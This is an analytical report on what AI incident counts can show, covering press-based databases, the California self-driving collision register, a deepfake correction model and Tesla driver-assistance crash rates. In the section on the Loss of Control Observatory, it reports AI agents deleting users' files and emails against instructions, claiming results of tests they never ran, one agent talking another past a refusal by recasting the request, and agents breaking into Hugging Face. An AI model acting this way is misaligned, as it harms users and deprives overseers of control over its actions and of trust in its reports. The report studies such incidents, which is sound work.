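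The proposed study is still far off because of the data it requires. It would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, and even then it would reliably detect only differences of threefold or more. It would also need the total number of deployments from which the incidents came. Experts would have to code the level of automation by hand, since most incident taxonomies, including AIID's, have no field for it.

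## News-based incident counts: deployment and press attention

Both large public databases show a steep rise in AI incidents. AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Its yearly count had stayed below 100 until 2022. AIM reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326.

News-based counts of AI incidents have risen, but AI use and press interest in AI have grown over the same years, and either could account for the rise. An increase over time, or with newer models, therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

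### What the totals contain

AIM's headline total is a poor guide to the trend in harm. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page listed about 18,935 entries in mid-November 2026, up from about 14,783 in May. That increase of nearly 700 entries a month isn't comparable with January's 435, because the totals include hazards and the January figure counts only incidents. The hazards listed in November include Norway's restrictions on new data centers and a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years. After *Whose Risks Count?* removed hazards and merged duplicates, only 6,129 AIM incidents remained for the period from 2016 to early September 2026.

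The mix of harms has changed too. TIME reported in January 2026 that, since 2023, deepfake video incidents had outnumbered those from self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Reports of people using AI maliciously had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. A rise in the total that comes mostly from scams is weak evidence of whether, for example, hiring software has become more harmful.

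A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey gives some evidence that doesn't depend on the press. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of the business leaders surveyed reported AI incidents in their own organisations. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The affected firms therefore seem to have had more incidents, but they may also have been using AI more, and the survey figures don't adjust for that.

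### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD says on its AIM page that AI incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The incident count has risen, but AI news in general has risen faster. This weakens the case for alarm, because readers who see more stories about AI harms are also seeing more AI stories of every kind.

A fall in recorded incidents relative to AI news doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the volume of AI news doesn't measure AI use. Suppose AI news doubles while recorded incidents grow by a factor of 1.9, so the ratio of incidents to news falls by 5%. Recorded incidents per use would have fallen by 37% if AI use tripled over the same period, but risen by 27% if use grew by only half. News about funding rounds and elections can also lower the ratio by adding to AI news without anyone using AI more.

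The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) applies the same idea within AIM. It sorts press reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that some themes have a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share and some an intermittent one. Because the shares add up to 100%, privacy would lose share if the number of privacy stories doubled while a surge in deepfake stories tripled total coverage.

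### Self-driving incidents against a mandatory register

For self-driving cars, press-based counts can be checked against a better record, the mandatory collision reports held by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 self-driving incidents from AIID, covering July 2014 to February 2025. AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions.

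The monthly figures barely move together. Their correlation is 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. Late reporting doesn't explain this, since shifting AIID's series by up to six months in either direction raises the correlation to 0.199 at most, and no shift gives a statistically significant result. With 85 months of data, a correlation of 0.123 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.33. The data therefore rule out a close match but not a modest one. (Abraham and colleagues give the overlap as 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

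They also compared the two records using a six-phase scheme modeled on epidemic surveillance. A type of harm may move from *no evidenced occurrence* through *rare occurrence* and *rapid expansion* to *endemic and unmitigated*, and then, if controls work, to *endemic and mitigated* and *rare and mitigated*. The phase is meant to guide the policy response, such as watching for early signs or requiring audits.

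Each month's phase depends only on incident counts. A month without incidents goes into the first phase, and a month at the end of a three-month rise counts as rapid expansion. Other months are labeled by how far their count is above or below the long-run average. "Mitigated" therefore means only that the count was not high and not rising, even if nobody had acted to reduce the harm. AIID averages only 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, so a single incident puts a month above average, and the two "rare" phases never occur.

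The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so one can learn almost nothing about the DMV's phases from AIID's. Sparse data explain part of the disagreement. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and those months could not have matched because the DMV series never falls into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. Agreement was still poor in the other 39 months, when the records matched 13 times (33%), compared with roughly 21% expected by chance.

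The records also differ in scope. AIID's incidents come from several jurisdictions, and not all are collisions. They include allegations in 2021 that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The low correlation therefore reflects differences in subject matter as well as journalists' choices. A cleaner test would use only the AIID entries that describe California collisions involving companies in the register.

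The best evidence that press coverage distorts incident counts comes from a single case. In October 2023 Cruise, then one of the two main operators in California, suspended its driverless cars after one dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Self-driving incidents in AIID rose over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but a reader who relied on AIID would have missed the fall in Cruise's collisions.

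### The rate per million miles

Abraham and colleagues used the state's mileage figures to calculate an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024. AIID recorded 39 incidents in that period and the cars drove 23.4 million miles, an average of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents was flat over the period, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month.

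The estimate is too uncertain to support their conclusion that growth in deployment, not growing risk, drives the incident counts. Its p-value is 0.274, so if the rate had no trend at all, a slope at least this steep would turn up more than a quarter of the time. The 95% interval implied by the p-value runs from a fall of about 3 incidents per million miles over the four years to a rise of about 0.9. That fall would nearly eliminate recorded incidents, while the rise would be more than half the average rate. The figures do show that a flat count is compatible with a falling rate, which nobody could have noticed without the mileage.

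The rate also divides incidents from California and elsewhere by miles driven in California only. If companies expanded in other states during these years, the calculation would include their incidents there but not their miles, and so overstate the rate. Dividing by miles also doesn't correct for changes in the probability that an incident is recorded. If reporters lost interest in minor collisions as the cars became familiar, the recorded rate would fall even if the true rate stayed the same.

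The trend depends on which date the analyst uses. Abraham and colleagues found a decline when they dated incidents by when the reports appeared. When they used the dates the incidents happened, one regression over the full 128 months showed incidents rising by 44% about every 37 months. A straight line fitted to the monthly counts, also using the dates the incidents happened, shows no clear trend.

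Nor does a count distinguish a scraped bumper from a death. Abraham and colleagues tried weighting the incidents by severity and found a slight upward trend, with a p-value of 0.078. But the only severity rating available was one for national-security impact, which didn't give its top grade to the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 or the fatal Uber crash of 2018. That makes the result hard to interpret. (Crash rates for particular driving systems, which use better data, come later.)

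### Can experts recover what the statistics miss?

Abraham and colleagues accept that statistics on AIID alone are inadequate, but they argue that people who know the industry can do better with the same reports. They say in the abstract of their conference paper that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

The boundaries come from PELT, an algorithm that divides a series into stretches with different averages. It adds a penalty for each break so that it doesn't split the series at every random fluctuation. In the DMV data it found breaks in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. In the AIID data it found only three, two of which (February 2021 and November 2024) matched breaks in the DMV data.

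For the expert reading, Abraham and colleagues excluded the Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising those cars, and read the remaining reports for signs of new deployments. They picked out three events: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked the company's arrival as a competitor, and the Cruise accident of October 2023. They say this reading identified two of the most important breaks in the DMV data.

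The first event predates the DMV series used in the comparison, so only the other two can be checked. The two matches are presumably October 2023, which is two months from the August 2023 break, and June 2022, which is six months from the December 2021 break. If so, the experts found two of the five breaks, as many as PELT found in AIID, but missed both of PELT's. A six-month tolerance is also very generous. About three quarters of the months from January 2019 to February 2025 lie within six months of some DMV break, so a date picked at random would probably have matched too.

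The reading was probably also not independent of what the readers already knew. The experts appear to have been the authors, and they describe no separate panel and no attempt to hide the DMV results from the readers. They deliberately avoided companies' safety reports, but their paper had already plotted the DMV breaks and linked one of them to Cruise's suspension, among the best-known events in the industry's history. Someone who already knows about a break will easily find signs of it in the press reports.

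Abraham and colleagues assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents mainly reflect changes in miles driven. This may well be true of self-driving cars. But the assumption matters for judging whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because an expert who starts from it will attribute any increase in incidents to deployment and can't discover that the cars have become more dangerous. They acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in deployment and not in the underlying risk.

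A fair test would not be difficult to run. Several specialists could read AIID's reports on another technology and commit to a list of dates before seeing the official figures. The researchers would decide in advance how close a date must be to count as a hit, then compare the specialists' hits with the hits from randomly chosen dates.

### Correcting the count of deepfakes

Most AI harms have no official register, and deepfakes are the largest category of such harms in AIID. Abraham and colleagues analyzed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Their four-step procedure is the most complete attempt so far to remove the effects of deployment and press attention from a news-based count.

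1. **Correct for late reports.** Some recent incidents have not reached the database yet. Since 2021, half of the deepfake incidents have arrived within a day and 97.7% within four months, so the correction scales up only the last four months, by a factor of up to five.
2. **Allow for exposure.** Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. As a substitute, the researchers added up the stars, a kind of public bookmark, that users had given to eight deepfake and voice-cloning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A star loses half its weight every 24 months. This index enters the regression as an *offset*, which means that the model assumes twice the exposure will produce twice the incidents.
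3. **Allow for press attention.** Google searches for "deepfake" enter as a *covariate*, a variable whose effect the model estimates from the data. An increase of one standard deviation in searches goes with 88% more incidents (p = 0.121).
4. **Look for breaks.** The researchers compared the actual number of incidents in each month with the number the model expected, and ran PELT on the difference.

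With t for time, the model is:

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure)

Excess risk for a month is the logarithm of actual incidents divided by expected incidents. PELT detected a rise in March 2022, after which excess risk stayed 0.43 standard deviations above its average for the remaining 43 months. The raw count didn't surge until 2023, so Abraham and colleagues infer that the danger had grown a year before the increase appeared in the totals. They describe the change as irreversible.

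This excess measures how far the count departs from a fitted curve, not the risk per deepfake tool. The terms in t and t² allow the expected count to curve upwards over time for any reason. If deepfake tools had steadily become more harmful, the model would have included much of the increase in the expected trend and subtracted it. Abraham and colleagues then standardized the excess to average zero over the whole period, so high values after March 2022 have to come with low values before it.

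Those early values of the signal must also depend heavily on the number used in place of zero. AIID recorded only 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month before 2022, so most months had none, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### How firm is the March 2022 break?

Abraham and colleagues reran the analysis with different settings. They think the results confirm a lasting shift from a low state to a high one, but the date of the shift changes with the settings.

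| Analysis | Start of the high period | Excess risk (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Main result: 24-month half-life, three segments | March 2022 | +0.43 |
| Lower penalty, five segments | January 2023 | +0.69, then +0.05 from February 2025 |
| Rerun with 6-month half-life | February 2022 | +0.88 |
| Rerun with 12-month half-life | February 2022 | +0.57 |
| Rerun with 24-month half-life | September 2021 | +0.50 |

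The last row uses the same half-life and penalty as the main result but still gives a different date. The five-segment version casts doubt on the word "irreversible", because the excess risk was back near its average in the final eight months, even though AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before. Abraham and colleagues say this could be a real return to normal or a result of the exposure index growing faster than the incidents, which leaves open whether the high period had ended.

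Abraham and colleagues tie the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But they describe Roop in their appendix as the tool that triggered a "2023 viral explosion". If Roop took off in 2023, it can hardly explain a break in March 2022. It would fit the January 2023 break somewhat better, but the press's sudden interest in generative AI could also explain that break, and they admit they cannot fully separate this interest from a real increase in harm. Uneven collection could also explain it. The security firm RockCyber, citing an earlier analysis of the database, writes that AIID's intake dipped in 2022 because of a limitation in collecting reports, not because there were fewer incidents. If a dip of that kind ended around the new year, recorded incidents would jump in January 2023 even if the actual number of incidents had not changed.

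From the same data, Abraham and colleagues concluded that a TikTok policy of August 2020 significantly reduced deepfake risk. They compared the three months before the policy with the three months after. Three-month periods at that time averaged less than one incident, so a single report more or less could have produced the effect.

### Stars and searches as stand-ins

GitHub stars are a weak measure of how many deepfakes people make, because users can star a project without running it or run it without starring it. The index also leaves out commercial apps and voice-cloning services, which scammers with no technical skill would probably prefer. Its eight projects were the most popular as of December 2025, so it includes tools because they later succeeded and omits any that people used widely in 2019 and then abandoned.

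The index's scaling is also a problem. The researchers fitted it to a range from 10 to 100, so exposure can grow at most tenfold, however much the stars increased. Between the first segment and the last, recorded incidents rose from 0.2 to 6.5 a month, or about 32 times. If the real use of deepfake tools grew a hundredfold, incidents per use fell by about two thirds, but the model would have to explain the increase through searches or the time trend.

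Searches can be both a cause and an effect of the incident count. Public interest leads reporters to cover more deepfakes, and the correction aims to remove this bias. But a shocking deepfake also leads people to search Google. Suppose a new tool doubles the number of harmful deepfakes, so that recorded incidents go from 5 to 10 a month, and the news raises searches by one standard deviation. The model then predicts 88% more incidents, or 9.4, which leaves an excess of only 6% over the prediction and wrongly attributes most of the real increase to press attention.

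The database can itself attract press coverage that raises its later counts. In early 2026 AIID wrote on its blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported the finding, which it credited to a "study", under a headline about fraud on an industrial scale. Stories like this may well prompt readers to search for deepfakes and submit more of them to AIID.

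The size of the adjustment is also uncertain. A 95% interval for the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in searches runs from about 15% fewer incidents to just over four times as many. PELT doesn't account for this uncertainty because it treats the corrected series as exact. Using the previous month's searches would help a little, since this month's incidents can't have caused them, but a scandal lasting several months would still affect both.

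A negative control, such as wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, might be more informative than another adjustment. AIID's editors also record these arrests, and face-swapping software can't cause them. If recorded arrests jumped at the same time as deepfake incidents, a change in how the press or the editors collect AI stories would become a more likely explanation for at least part of the deepfake jump. If they didn't, coverage could still have changed, because newsrooms have limited staff and reporters who took up deepfakes may have stopped covering facial recognition.

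## Incidents gathered from social media: attention and growing use of agents

Newspapers rarely report it when an AI agent ignores an instruction or lies about its work, so press-based databases contain few such cases. The Loss of Control Observatory looks for them on X instead. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its counts have risen steeply, and its researchers tried to account for the possibility that they rose because people are paying more attention to AI misbehaviour.

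### How a post becomes an incident

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and its first results. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the AI's users or developers did not intend. The Observatory also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned (an agent deletes files against an explicit instruction) or only covert (an agent reports the results of a test it never ran).

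The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep any doubtful posts, discarded 94.6% of them. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining 183,420 posts and their screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of the evidence. Excluding laboratory experiments, 895 posts scored at least 5, which requires a clear transcript or screenshot and behaviour better explained by scheming than by a mundane error. Many of these posts described the same events, including 112 about one agent that had deleted a user's emails. Merging the duplicates left 698 incidents.

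Two human experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Claude's scores agreed with their consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.77 against 0.70). This is encouraging, although it is easier to agree with the average of two people than with either one. The sample is also too small to detect rare mistakes, which matter here because only about one post in 200 qualifies. If Claude wrongly passed 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, it would produce about 367 false reports.

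### The case for looking on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that the method is fast. Press-based databases can take months to add an event, and the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. Without any AI company's cooperation, software could find a post on X within minutes, perhaps soon enough for a government to intervene. The method also finds far more of these cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that AIID added 148 incidents of all kinds between May and July 2026, about half as many as the Observatory recorded in July alone. AIID's stricter entry rules probably account for some of that difference.

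Their other argument is that the behaviour occurred in ordinary use. In a laboratory, a model may detect a test and behave differently, or the experimenters may have set up a situation that invites misconduct. Data from X avoid the second problem but only partly avoid the first, since the researchers found several models that treated real requests as tests and adjusted their answers.

Gathering incidents from social media works best for finding out whether a behaviour happens at all outside the laboratory. In one case, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked Google's Gemini to transcribe a video. Gemini refused, then complied when Claude Code presented the request as an aid for people with hearing impairments. If the record of this exchange is authentic, it is enough to show that the behaviour happens, regardless of how many agents were running or how many people were watching.

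A trend is much harder to establish, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge. Users can fake screenshots or misreport the context. An agent that deletes a database may have misunderstood its instructions rather than pursued a goal of its own. X attracts technology professionals, many of whom can't share their employers' transcripts. The researchers expect the true number of incidents to be higher than their count, and say the method cannot reliably track changes in how prone models are to scheme.

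### How much of the increase does attention explain?

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, an increase of 4.9 times. To allow for attention, the researchers used the posts that had passed the first filter, which they treat as a measure of how much people were discussing scheming. These rose from 31,159 to 53,449, or 1.7 times. If incidents had only kept pace with discussion, there would have been about 111 in the last period. The growth left over is:

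4.9 / 1.7 ≈ 2.9

How much growth remains after adjustment depends on the control used. Posts that mention AI with any negative reaction grew only by a factor of 1.3, and dividing by that figure leaves nearly fourfold growth in incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also fitted a regression that included both control series, which lowered the estimated growth in incidents from about 47% a month to about 27%. The lower rate compounds to 2.6 times over the four months between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last. All of these figures are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers reasonably conclude that a general increase in talk about AI doesn't account for the rise.

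Dividing the number of incidents by the volume of discussion may still correct too little, because that volume doesn't measure how well people document what they saw. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score. A 5 differs from a 4 mainly in having clearer evidence and weaker innocent explanations. If users learned from widely shared examples to post the whole exchange instead of one odd line, the same behaviour would move from 4 to 5 and enter the count, even if the number of posts stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that more reporting of high-quality evidence could explain part of the rise.

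The same division may also correct too much, because shocking incidents cause discussion, just as shocking deepfakes cause Google searches. If new incidents had caused all the extra discussion, no correction would be needed and the growth factor would remain 4.9. The growth that attention does not explain could therefore be higher or lower than the corrected factor of 2.9.

### What the remainder mixes together

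Suppose that twice as many people ran agents in March as in October, and that the average task took 45% more steps. Agents would then have had 2.9 times as many opportunities to misbehave (2 × 1.45), which would account for the whole remainder with no change in behaviour per step. These figures are invented, but that much growth would not be surprising for a product that was spreading quickly.

New launches also make the monthly count harder to interpret. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list nine launches or groups of launches between November and March, including Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal agents. A launch can bring in new users, prompt enthusiasts to post what the new model does, and change how agents behave. These effects begin at about the same time, so they can't be separated using the monthly count.

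Some of the remainder could also come from users getting better at detecting incidents. Better detection by the Observatory probably didn't contribute, at least in this period, because the researchers apparently scored the autumn posts with the same model and instructions as the later ones. That model, Opus 4.6, came out only in February 2026, so they must have scored the autumn posts after that.

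The discussion series reflects agent use only when users post about it. A developer who ran one agent in October and ten in March may have posted nothing about the other nine. Running a task for three hours instead of ten minutes also adds nothing to the series unless something strange happens. The series covers complaints about all kinds of chatbots, whereas most of this year's incidents came from software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions*. So agents could have spread rapidly among developers while general discussion of AI misbehaviour grew slowly.

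### Better control series

The number of agent sessions would correct for growth in use, and the number of actions the agents took would also correct for longer tasks. Only the companies that run the models have these figures, and those companies would have to break the figures down by model and month. Neither figure would correct for attention, so an analyst would still need a measure of posting habits.

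Posts about harmless agent errors could serve as a negative control. A developer whose agent writes clumsy code or gets stuck in a loop may post a screenshot for much the same reasons as one whose agent disobeys. Posts about harmless errors should become more numerous as people use more agents, give them longer tasks and share transcripts more often, but not as agents become more inclined to scheme. If these posts also increased 4.9-fold, there would be little reason to think that scheming had become more common per task. If they increased only 1.7-fold, a change in behaviour would be more plausible, though a fashion for posting about scheming in particular could produce the same result.

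The Observatory already has some of the necessary data. It instructs Claude to mark whether a post describes a mundane error, whether it contains a transcript, and which model is involved. The researchers could count the posts that describe a mundane error by an agent and include a transcript, although their search terms and first filter would have missed many. Newer models also probably make fewer mundane errors, so the count would grow more slowly than use and the correction would be too small.

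Another check is to look at an older model that stayed in service unchanged. If its recorded incidents per session also rose between October and March, a change in the model could not be the reason. Users might be giving it harder tasks or posting more of what they saw.

### The July 2026 increase

The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), which summarises a report the Centre published on 28 August. In July the public also learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The attack began in a test, so the Observatory's rules should exclude it from the count, but news of it may have made people more alert to misbehaviour by their own agents.

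The increase is too large to be due to chance, but it started from a low point. June's 158 incidents amount to 5.3 a day, about half the March peak of 10.5. July averaged 9.9 a day, still below that peak. The News International's headline, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026), is correct only for the 30 days to 7 August, when the average reached 11.3 a day.

The fall between March and June matters as much as the rise in July. People seem unlikely to have cut their use of agents by half in those months. Models may have improved, users may have tired of posting, or the Observatory may have changed its search or scoring. Something other than a change in use apparently halved the count, and its reversal could have doubled the count again.

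The possible explanations for July predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Timing | Severity | Models involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention after the Hugging Face news | Jump after the disclosure, then a decline | More minor cases | All, perhaps OpenAI's most |
| More people running agents | Gradual rise | No change | Those gaining users |
| Longer tasks | Gradual rise | More serious cases | Agents from any developer |
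| A new model that behaves worse | Jump at its launch | More serious cases | Mainly the new model |
| A change in the Observatory's method | Jump on the day of the change | Could go either way | All |

Profile's *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* dates OpenAI's disclosure to 22 July. If incidents had continued at June's rate until then, about 195 would have had to occur in the last ten days of July, or nearly 20 a day, to reach the monthly total. A jump of that size would be clear in daily counts but can't be seen in a monthly total.

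The published total for the 30 days to 7 August was 338 incidents, 32 more than for July. Since both periods include 9 to 31 July, the first seven days of August must have had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July. If early July was like June, early August averaged between 10 and 11 incidents a day. The count was therefore probably still high two weeks after the disclosure. That fits both a gradual rise and continuing attention, since Anthropic disclosed three breaches of its own around the start of August.

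The evidence on severity weighs somewhat against attention being the only cause. People who post because of a news story will presumably add minor cases they would otherwise have ignored, which should lower the share of serious ones. Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the Observatory instead found a growing share of incidents at its more serious levels, particularly for deception and for conflict with users' intentions. It doesn't specify when that share rose, so the change may have come before July. Fuller transcripts could also make deception easier to recognise, and longer tasks would give agents more chances to do something serious. Most of the incidents still caused no major harm.

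A breakdown of incidents by model would be the most useful evidence, but the press accounts of the Centre's report don't give one. If incidents rose sharply for one new model and not for the others, it would be hard to attribute the rise to general attention. Telling whether that model behaved worse or just had more users would still require the number of sessions.

### When one count feeds another

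AIM logged the news of the July increase as an incident in its own right, in the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. AIM's software generated an explanation for the classification that cites "multiple realized harms", including cyberattacks on real people. But the attacks in the news coverage took place during tests by AI companies and government, and the Observatory excludes such tests from its count. AIM may also have logged those attacks separately, in which case this entry counts them again.

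One extra entry barely affects a database that adds hundreds a month. A reader who treats the Observatory and AIM as independent sources that confirm each other could make a larger mistake, because part of AIM's evidence is a news story about the Observatory.

Publicity about the Observatory's count could also increase the count, as may have happened with AIID's deepfake count, if developers who read about it in late August began to post more of what their agents did. The Observatory could test for this by comparing daily incidents just before and just after 28 August, then repeating the comparison each time it publishes new figures. If incidents regularly jumped after publication, whatever models had come out that week, that would suggest the publicity was adding to the count.

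## Driver-assistance crash rates: road type, driver and reporting

Carmakers can measure exposure far better than people who count deepfakes or misbehaving agents, because connected cars transmit both their crashes and their mileage. Carmakers can therefore calculate driver-assistance crash rates per mile. These rates can still mislead, because drivers choose when to turn the system on, and they mostly do so on roads where crashes are rarer even without it.

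Level 2 driver-assistance systems steer the car and control its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, claimed that airbag crashes in Teslas had fallen by almost 40% after the company added Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, which used data obtained through a lawsuit, rejected the claim because of problems with the mileage figures.

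Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates for its cars in 2018. Until early 2021, the cars went 1.46 to 2.35 times as far between crashes on Autopilot as when people drove them with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

### Goodall's reanalysis

Noah Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined how much of Autopilot's lower crash rate was due to the roads. On average, the rate was 43% lower than the rate for manual driving. But Tesla recommended Autopilot only for freeways (motorways), where cars crash less often per mile. Road type is therefore a common cause of both Autopilot use and crash risk.

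Tesla's reports did not divide crashes or miles by road type, so Goodall used data from two other studies. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study had tracked 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot miles but only 30% of their manual miles on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as freeways. In a national study of 3,500 drivers, participants crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

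If r is Autopilot's crash rate on freeways, Autopilot's published overall rate must equal r × (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01). Solving for r gives the freeway rate, and multiplying that by 2.01 gives the rate on other roads. Goodall then averaged the two rates, weighting them by the national study's mix of 28% freeway and 72% other driving. This is the adjustment formula with road type as the common cause. The table shows the calculation for the third quarter of 2018, when the gap was close to its average. Rates are crashes per 100 million miles, rounded to whole numbers.

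| | Autopilot | Manual with active safety |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles on freeways | 93% | 30% |
| Published rate | 30 | 52 |
| Implied rate on freeways | 28 | 31 |
| Implied rate on other roads | 56 | 61 |
| Rate with 28% of miles on freeways | 48 | 53 |

After adjustment, Autopilot's advantage shrinks from 43% to 8% in this quarter, and from 43% to 10% on average over all 11 quarters. In two quarters of 2019, its adjusted crash rate was higher than the manual rate, by 7% and 9%. Even if Autopilot had made no difference to safety on any road, its crash rate would have been 37% lower than the manual rate with these shares of freeway driving.

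Drivers' ages matter more in comparisons between Teslas and other cars. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed US drivers. Young drivers crash far more often than middle-aged ones, so having few of them lowers Tesla's crash rates with or without Autopilot. Goodall found that adjusting to the national age mix raised those rates by about 11%. The adjustment does not explain the gap between Autopilot and manual driving, because he had to assume the same age mix for both.

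The remaining 10% may not be an effect of Autopilot either. Some driver-assistance features don't work in rain or snow, so more of the driving in bad weather would be manual. Drivers also often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to leave a freeway, and both are riskier than staying in lane.

### How firm is the 10%?

Goodall's result depends heavily on the figure of 2.01, which comes from ordinary cars. Tesla counted a crash when an airbag or other restraint deployed, which it said covered nearly any crash at about 12 mph or more. Goodall judged that the closest match in the national study was all crashes that were severe or bad enough to report to the police. Choosing a different category gives a very different result, even with the rest of his calculation unchanged.

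| Crashes used to compare the roads | Rate on other roads ÷ rate on freeways | Autopilot's adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag crashes, national study | 0.9 | 47% lower |
| Severe crashes, national study | 1.8 | 15% lower |
| Severe and police-reportable crashes (Goodall's choice) | 2.0 | 10% lower |
| Airbag or restraint crashes of manually driven Teslas, 2025 | 3.5 | 34% higher |

The first row is based on only about nine airbag crashes, too few to rely on. The last row is based on more than 12,000 crashes, but it covers later cars and defines highways differently, so it does not show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous. Goodall showed convincingly that road type could account for most of the apparent benefit. His estimate of the remainder is much less certain, and better data on crashes by road and mode could raise or lower it.

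### What Tesla publishes now

In January 2023 Tesla revised its past reports and merged its two manual driving categories, with and without active safety features, into one. This made Autopilot look even safer. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla had originally reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot, 51% lower than the 48.8 in manual driving with active safety features. The revised Autopilot figure was 21.6, 79% lower than the 101.6 in the merged manual category.

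The new merged rate for manual driving is hard to explain. Automatic emergency braking switches itself on at the start of every drive, so nearly all manual miles should have had some active safety feature running, and the rate should have been close to 48.8. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, calculated that the new rate would make sense only if miles with these features running were about 1% of manual driving that quarter. He thought Tesla might have left out some of the data on cars with the features running, but could not confirm this from the published figures.

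Tesla was still publishing unadjusted Autopilot figures in late 2025. For the third quarter, Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* gives one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it. Reading this gap as a sixfold safety benefit would repeat the error Goodall identified.

Tesla has published better data on its newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is also Level 2, but it works on city streets as well as highways. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, part of an application for European approval, breaks down North American crashes and mileage from January to October 2025 by four road types. The table shows "major" collisions, in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, per million miles. The manual driving figures are for Teslas with active safety features.

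| Road | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles | Manual rate | FSD rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 46% | 63% | 0.213 | 0.118 | −45% |
| Arterial | 10% | 11% | 0.459 | 0.144 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 33% | 22% | 0.760 | 0.383 | −50% |
| Local | 11% | 4% | 0.999 | 0.597 | −40% |
| All roads, crude | | | 0.507 | 0.200 | −61% |
| All roads, with the manual mix of miles | | | 0.507 | 0.262 | −48% |

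Road type still inflates FSD's apparent safety advantage, but by much less than before, because drivers now use FSD on all kinds of road. Reweighting by road type reduces the crude advantage from 61% to 48%. Readers can avoid this distortion by using the separate rates for each road type, but pooled figures still circulate. In 2026, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported a single rate of one major collision per 5.3 million FSD miles in the US and Canada.

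Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of a particular stretch of road, and that some confounding may remain. The FSD figures also cover only vehicles with Tesla's newer "Hardware 4" computer, while the manual figures include older ones. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, adds that owners who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers or live in places with better roads. He also cites reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, which leaves some of the hardest driving to humans.

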